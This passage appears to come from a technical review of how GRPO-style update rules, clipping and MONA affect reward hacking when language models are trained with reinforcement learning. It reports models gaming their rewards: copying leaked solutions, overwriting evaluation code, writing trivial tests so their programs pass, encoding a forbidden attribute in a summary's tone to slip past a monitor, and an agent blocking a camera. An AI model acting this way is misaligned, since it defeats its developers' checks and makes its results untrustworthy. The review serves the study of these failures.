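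In a separate analysis of the exploits, Liu and colleagues rewrote 781 strategies from reinforcement learning as general templates and grouped them into 167 patterns. Only 23 of these patterns appeared in more than one broad area of regulation.

The same training also worked with four other models from the Qwen and Gemma families, which recovered between 46.25% and 51.88% of the historical patches. All four recovered less than the 53.75% that untrained Qwen3-30B-A3B recovered with best-of-n. Without best-of-n results for these four models, we can't tell how much of their recall came from training.

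## How variance, bias and sampling breadth in policy-gradient updates affect exploits

The SocioHack experiments compared policy-gradient training with other kinds of search, but they used only one update rule, Dr. GRPO. The update rule determines how much one high score changes the weights, so it could affect how quickly an exploit becomes common in the model's outputs after it first appears.

### A single success in a group

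Suppose k of the G rollouts in a GRPO group earn 1 and the rest earn 0. The mean reward is m = k/G and the standard deviation is √(m(1 − m)), so each success has the advantage

(1 − m) / √(m(1 − m)) = √((G − k)/k).

A lone success gets an advantage of √(G − 1), and each failure gets −1/√(G − 1). With mean-centring only, as in Dr. GRPO, a lone success gets 1 − 1/G, which is always below 1.

| Group size | Lone success, GRPO | Each failure, GRPO | Lone success, mean-centring only |
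|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 0.88 |
| 16 | 3.87 | −0.26 | 0.94 |
| 64 | 7.94 | −0.13 | 0.98 |

Some software uses the sample standard deviation, which is slightly larger than the population standard deviation, so the only successful rollout in a group of G gets an advantage of (G − 1)/√G, or 2.47 in a group of eight. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) proves that no rollout's advantage can exceed this value, whatever rewards the evaluator gives.

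The table exaggerates the effect of a large group, because the update also averages over the G rollouts. Let p be the probability that a rollout uses an exploit, and suppose nothing else earns a reward. If p is far below 1/G, the exploit appears in a share Gp of groups and contributes √(G − 1)/G each time. Its expected push on the weights is about

Gp · √(G − 1)/G = p√(G − 1).

Going from 8 to 64 rollouts triples this push. With mean-centring only, the push is p(1 − 1/G), which grows by just an eighth.

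According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), when groups are very large, each prompt's push is proportional to √(p(1 − p)) under GRPO and p(1 − p) under Dr. GRPO, where p is the pass rate. At p = 0.001, these are about 0.032 and 0.001, so GRPO's normalisation makes the push about 32 times stronger.

The same formulas apply to correct solutions. One that the model finds once in 1,000 attempts gets the same advantage as an equally rare exploit. Removing the normalisation would slow the spread of both.

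### When an exploit gains nothing

An exploit that earns a reward of 1 has an advantage of zero if every honest rollout in its group also earns 1. If six honest solutions and one exploit pass in a group of eight and the remaining rollout fails, the exploit's advantage is √(1/7), or about 0.38, which is a seventh of what it would be if the exploit were the only rollout to pass.

On many training tasks, a model either fails every attempt or passes every attempt. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes sampling eight answers to each coding problem from a 7-billion-parameter model before training. The model failed all eight on 28% of the problems and passed all eight on 24%. On the problems it always failed, honest attempts would produce no update, and the first exploit would receive the full advantage of 2.65. Skywork's developers removed both kinds of problem because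 they give no training signal. This also removed the tasks on which an exploit would have gained most, and some that the model might have learned to solve.

Graded scores offer no such protection, because an exploit can outscore honest work that has already succeeded. Suppose seven honest GPU kernels each score 0.90 and an exploit scores 0.91. GRPO divides by the group's tiny standard deviation, so the exploit's advantage is 2.65, the same as if the honest kernels had all scored zero. With mean-centring alone, its advantage would be less than 0.01.

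Dividing by the standard deviation of a group's rewards has caused training to collapse. *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical* (2026) describes earlier work on rewards with a small added term, such as a length penalty. When every answer in a group is wrong, only the added term differs between rollouts, and normalisation cancels the small coefficient meant to keep it minor. In one of the cited studies, removing the division or dropping groups in which every rollout failed could prevent the collapse.

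A single inflated score can also make the update penalise an honest solution. If an exploit scores 10, an honest solution scores 1 and six failures score 0, the group mean is 1.375, so the honest solution gets a negative advantage. *STAR-GRPO* (2026) calls this distortion of the group baseline a structural weakness of group-relative training. It assesses each rollout twice and gives less weight to rewards that the two assessments do not support.

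Penalties for exploits become weaker as the exploits spread. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* considers a group of K rollouts containing h hacks. If an auditor lowers the reward of every hack from a to c, the mean falls too, so each hack's mean-centred advantage drops by only

(a − c)(1 − h/K).

Cutting a hack's reward from 1 to 0 lowers its advantage by 0.875 if one rollout in eight is a hack, by only 0.125 if seven are, and not at all if all eight are.

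### Experiments on group size and normalisation

*MO-GRPO* (2025) comes closest to a test of group size. The task was English-to-Japanese translation, with one reward for translation quality and another for readability. As the group size under GRPO rose from 2 to 6, the readability score rose from 0.77 to 0.87 while the quality score fell from 0.67 to 0.64.

The different scales of the two rewards seem to have caused the problem. Normalising each reward separately kept quality between 0.68 and 0.69 and readability between 0.75 and 0.76 at every group size. Rescaling both rewards by fixed amounts, estimated in advance, also prevented the hacking. Larger groups may therefore make an existing imbalance worse, but quality fell by only 0.03.

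*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports that DAPO, a variant of GRPO, performed worst with groups of two, the smallest size, and no KL penalty. The responses from that run were noticeably shorter than those from larger groups or from runs with a penalty. Because the run also lacked a KL penalty, it cannot show the effect of group size alone. The same study found that GRPO with a small KL penalty tended towards short answers, sometimes without any reasoning, that still earned a reward. The study calls this reward hacking, although some tasks may require only a short correct answer.

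Models can learn to hack rewards even when the update does not divide by the standard deviation. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* planted errors in an evaluator and found similar results with DAPO, which divides by it, and Dr. GRPO, which does not. The RLOO update in Maco-RL also skips the division, and models trained with it still learned to copy leaked solutions.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of group size or normalisation. Increasing group size adds rollouts per prompt, makes the baseline more accurate and raises the maximum advantage, and no study has varied one of these alone while measuring how often an exploit occurs. Gupta and Joshi also list the interaction between group size and correlated evaluator errors as unexplored. Raising the temperature can also broaden sampling, and in SocioHack it tended to uncover more loopholes with the group size unchanged.

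### Credit for every step of a lucky run

When only the final outcome earns a reward, GRPO gives every token the model wrote in a rollout the same advantage. An agent might make 40 tool calls, of which one finds the answer and 39 achieve nothing. If that rollout is the only success among eight, all 40 calls get an advantage of 2.65. In a failed rollout, GRPO also penalises every sensible step.

Suppose half of all rollouts list a directory twice, a habit that has no effect on success. In a group of eight with one success, the habit gets a net weight of about +1.3 if the successful rollout had it and −1.3 if not. These errors average out over many groups. But each update changes the model that produces the next group, so a useless habit can become more common through a run of luck.

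Longer rollouts make the problem worse because the variance of the estimate grows in proportion to the number of steps, if each step adds a similar amount of independent noise. An agent that makes 100 calls would then need about 100 times as many rollouts as an agent that makes one call for an equally good estimate of the value of one decisive step. This cannot explain why models hacked more on longer chains in Thaman's benchmark, because those models were not being trained.

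Copying a leaked solution causes the rollout to pass, so it appears disproportionately in successful rollouts and its average advantage is positive. More data will not cancel this advantage the way it would for an incidental action such as listing a directory twice. Outcome-only credit also reinforces whatever else the agent did in the same rollout, such as searching for the file or inventing an explanation for its answer.

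Changing how training credits a rollout can reduce hacking even when the evaluator stays the same. Gupta and Joshi describe *From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026), in which a model could overwrite its evaluation code. Wu and Tang found a direction in the model's internal activity that tracked the use of shortcuts, then reduced the advantage of rollouts that scored highly on it. The hacking rate of Phi-4-mini fell from 99.9% to 24.9%, and its success rate on programming problems rose from 1.2% to 12.0%. This method needs information that the evaluator's score does not provide, so a better estimate of the ordinary gradient could not replace it.

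### Differences between seeds

A seed fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the order of the data and the tokens the model samples. When Li and colleagues trained a small model against a language-model judge with ten seeds, five runs collapsed on the MATH dataset. Gupta and Joshi add that the model usually settled on empty responses within about 170 steps. Only the seed differed between runs, so whether the model learned the exploit within the training budget depended on chance.

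An exploit's early history could produce this split. If the exploit first succeeds in a group where every other attempt fails, it gets an advantage of 2.65. If one honest attempt in the group also succeeds, both get 1.73. If the first try at the exploit is clumsy and fails, the update makes further tries less likely. Wu and Tang observed a similar delay, in which early hacking failed, the model returned to honest work, and hacking later succeeded. This happened most readily when rewards for honest work were scarce.

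Ten seeds are too few to estimate a collapse rate precisely. Five collapses in ten runs are consistent with a true rate between 19% and 81%. If five of ten runs collapsed with one optimiser and two of ten with another, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 35% of the time. Many comparisons in this field use even fewer runs.

Hacking varies between models as well as between seeds. In *Countdown-Code* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), two of eight models learned to hack under reinforcement learning alone. Six models were trained on example solutions before reinforcement learning, and only 1.2% of those solutions contained hacking. Two of the six, both from the Qwen family, began to hack within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, while Llama-3.1-8B hacked little or not at all. A few early examples of hacking can therefore have a large effect, but the effect depends on the model.

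### Length and difficulty biases

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, identified two biases in GRPO and proposed Dr. GRPO to remove them.

The first comes from dividing each response's loss by its length. With an advantage of +1, every token in a 10-token answer gets a weight of 0.1, while every token in a 1,000-token answer gets 0.001. Among successful responses, the update favours short ones. Among failures, it penalises each token of a long response less, so wrong answers tend to grow longer.

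*RL in Name Only?* (2025) found evidence that incorrect responses drive the growth in output length. A simpler training method produced longer outputs when it used both correct and incorrect responses than when it used only correct ones.

Longer wrong answers do not earn a higher score, so the length bias alone is not reward hacking. It can still mislead developers, who often read growing responses as a sign of better reasoning. Liu and colleagues found that Dr. GRPO stopped wrong answers from getting longer while maintaining reasoning performance, without any change to the evaluator. The bias could also help a very short exploit, such as an answer consisting only of "Thought process:", because each of its tokens gets a large weight, but Liu and colleagues did not test this.

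The second is the extra weight that normalisation gives to very easy and very hard prompts. Using Llama-3.1-8B's pass rates on 215,608 mathematics problems, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* estimates that these prompts receive 24.7% of the total gradient under GRPO and 13.9% under Dr. GRPO. On very hard prompts, the extra weight more strongly reinforces any exploit that works where honest attempts fail.

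*DisCO* (2025) argues that Dr. GRPO still has a difficulty bias because it weights each prompt by p(1 − p), where p is the prompt's pass rate. But this weight follows from maximising the average pass rate, since a small change in the model has the largest effect on prompts it passes about half the time. A developer may prefer another weighting, but that would change the objective rather than correct an error in the estimate.

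Liu and colleagues also dropped the KL penalty, arguing that rule-based evaluators remain accurate as the model changes. That argument does not hold for the flawed test suites and timers that coding agents have exploited.

### Random rewards and the clipping rule

A random reward contains nothing to exploit, so training with one can show whether the optimiser changes behaviour by itself. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, giving each response a reward of 0 or 1 at random with equal probability. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct. Llama and OLMo models generally gained nothing from random rewards or got worse.

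Shao and colleagues proposed that the gain came from GRPO's clipping rule. Random advantages average zero, so without clipping the expected update is also zero. With clipping, a token stops contributing to the update once its probability has moved 20% in the direction of its advantage. A token with a probability of 0.02 reaches the upper limit at 0.024. For a token with a probability of 0.85, the limit would be 1.02, which is above 1, so clipping never limits its increase. Over many updates, this asymmetry could make common behaviour more common.

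Before training with random rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code. It answered correctly 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%, which would raise accuracy even though the rewards did not depend on whether answers were correct.

To test whether clipping explains the gain, Shao and colleagues removed its effect in three ways, and the reliable gain disappeared. But two of these ways also cut the number of weight updates to an eighth. The third, which deleted clipping from the code, produced erratic runs that sometimes improved greatly, depending on the seed. The test supports the clipping explanation but doesn't settle it. Shao and colleagues left the exact mechanism to future work in the original paper, but the abstract of their 2026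 revision presents clipping as the explanation.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) disputes that explanation. It argues that the model had seen the test problems in pretraining and that random rewards merely helped it retrieve the answers. According to Gupta and Joshi, when given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the model could complete 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Random rewards brought no meaningful improvement on newly generated ten-step calculations.

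In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that clipping under random rewards makes a model's outputs more predictable, but that greater predictability alone does not improve accuracy. According to Gupta and Joshi, Chen and colleagues also consider the clipping bias too small to carry a learning signal and find gains in models outside the Qwen family.

The starting accuracy is also in doubt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compare the accuracies reported in several papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardised evaluations. Shao and colleagues measured 49.4% before training and about 71% after training with random rewards, but Liu and colleagues measured 69.0% for the same untrained model when they gave it the questions without a prompt template. Much of the apparent gain may therefore have come from undoing the effect of an unsuitable prompt.

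If clipping favours common behaviour, it should slow the growth of a rare exploit. A token whose probability could rise by at most 20% per round would need about 34 rounds to go from 0.001 to 0.5. The limit is looser in practice, because clipping removes a token's gradient but other updates can still change its probability. Shao and colleagues did not measure exploits, so this effect remains hypothetical.

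### Random and systematic errors in the evaluator

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) predicts that when an evaluator's errors are random, the outcome of training depends on the sign of J, which is 1 minus the sum of the evaluator's wrong-acceptance and wrong-rejection rates. The model learns if J is positive, drifts if J is zero and collapses if J is negative.

Gupta and Joshi report that experiments on code generation were consistent with this, but that the type of error also mattered. With J fixed at 0.3, the final score was 16.0 when most errors were wrong rejections and 14.6 when most were wrong acceptances, compared with 20.8 for training without errors.

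The effect of reward errors also depends on how they are arranged within a group. *An Imperfect Verifier Is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) reports that reversing every reward in up to 15% of groups kept the best result within two points of clean training, while reversing 10% of individual rewards lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

One possible explanation is GRPO's normalisation. Suppose all eight rollouts in a group are wrong and receive a reward of 0. Reversing every reward gives them all 1, so every advantage stays at zero. If each reward instead has a 10% chance of being reversed, at least one wrong answer is rewarded in 57% of such groups. When exactly one is rewarded, its advantage is 2.65.

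Real evaluators make errors that resemble both patterns. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between an evaluator's errors on eight answers to the same question. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) suggests that such errors mainly make whole groups uniformly right or wrong, which removes the training signal instead of reversing it. The study could not separate correlated mistakes from differences in question difficulty.

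*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* compared random errors with systematic ones, using four rollouts per question and two models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B. Apart from the trigger words "python" and "Certainly", the planted errors had these effects:

| Evaluator error | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random errors, at moderate rates | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
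| Rejects correct answers written in English | Longer delay, then improvement |
| Accepts wrong answers close to the right one | Plateau below the normal level |
| Accepts close answers on one side only | Worse than accepting them on both sides |

The English case shows that models can also learn to avoid an evaluator's errors. Qwen switched to Chinese, while OLMo inserted repetitive English words that confused the language detector.

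The last two rows show that an evaluator's initial error rate is a poor guide to the harm it does. Accepting close answers on only one side of the correct value covers half the range, so the evaluator makes fewer mistakes at first. But it encourages the model to estimate consistently too high or too low, which did more harm, especially to OLMo. By the end, the evaluator was accepting nearly every wrong answer in both cases.

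The researchers also planted three-token phrases as triggers and measured how often each appeared before training and whether answers containing it tended to be correct. Common phrases caused collapse when they were associated with wrong answers and a plateau when they were associated with right ones. Rare phrases usually faded if they were associated with wrong answers, but those associated with right answers could still spread, because training that reinforced correct answers also reinforced the phrases in them.

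Similar faulty rewards can therefore help one model and ruin another. When Shao and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B only for including the word "python", the model used code in over 99% of answers within 20 steps, and its accuracy improved. When an evaluator accepted any answer containing that word, OLMo3-7B collapsed because it learned to write imitation code followed by an arbitrary number. The experiments also used different tasks and rewards, but the results fit the idea that an exploit does most harm when it displaces correct reasoning.

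Some systematic errors are too hard to exploit. Gupta and Joshi report that faulty tests in a set of programming problems raised Zhang's training reward by 8.37 points without affecting accuracy on other tests. The share of wrongly accepted programs did not grow over 800 steps. The tests rewarded particular wrong programs, and the model apparently found no general way to produce them.

Occasionally using an accurate evaluator can limit the damage. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, using one every ten steps mostly removed the plateaus, but preventing collapse required using one every second step. Even then, the model usually kept the trigger and combined it with correct reasoning.

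These findings may not apply to all models, because 44 of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

### Limiting credit across steps with MONA

Developers can also bias the update on purpose. Google DeepMind researchers Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed ignoring the effect of an action on later rewards. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses an action for its immediate reward plus the rewards that follow. MONA uses only

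immediate reward + approval,

where approval is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be, made without seeing its results.

One MONA experiment used Gemini 1.5 Flash in a two-step programming task. The model first wrote test cases, which another model scored for correctness but not for coverage. It then wrote a program and earned a reward for passing its own tests. Suppose thorough tests and trivial tests both earn 1 in the first step, but the model's programs then earn 0.4 on thorough tests and 1 on trivial ones. Ordinary training credits the test-writing step with the total from both steps, which is 1.4 for thorough tests and 2 for trivial ones, so it favours trivial tests. MONA credits that step only with its own reward of 1 in either case, so the model gains nothing by making its tests easy.

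Across ten seeds, ordinary training on average led to simple tests, high rewards and poor programs. MONA earned lower rewards but performed better on separate, thorough tests. Both methods used the same rewards and explored strategies that involved hacking, so the difference came from how they assigned credit. The prompt told the model to act as a bad programmer so that it had room to improve, which may have affected what it explored.

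In the second experiment, the model summarised a loan application and then decided whether to approve it from the summary alone. In the artificial data, the applicant's nationality perfectly predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Models with ordinary training learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone instead. For example, one described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. MONA models did about as well as possible without using nationality. Changing the stated nationality greatly reduced the ordinary models' accuracy but did not affect the MONA models. These results came from five seeds.

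The third experiment was a grid game in which an agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected the box falling in. The agent received a reward of 1 per box and lost 0.01 per move, so blocking the camera and pushing in a second box increased its total reward if this took fewer than 100 extra moves. Farquhar and colleagues varied how far ahead the agent optimised. MONA's one-step limit prevented the hack, while longer horizons led the agent to block the camera. When the overseer's approval was noisy, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task well, but some horizons still gave good results without hacking.

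The approval must not depend on what happens next. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues tried basing it on decisions by a copy of the model with fixed weights. Reward hacking returned because the model learned to write summaries that steered the copy's decisions according to nationality.

Under MONA, however, a model cannot learn a good long-term strategy from its results unless the overseer recognises the strategy's value. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's surprising move 37 against Lee Sedol, which a model trained with MONA would probably not have learned. For this reason, they did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025.

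Exploits that need only one step remain possible. In the programming task, a model could still write code that recognises each test case and returns the expected answer. Shorter steps would leave less room for such exploits, but the overseer would have to judge more actions without seeing their results.
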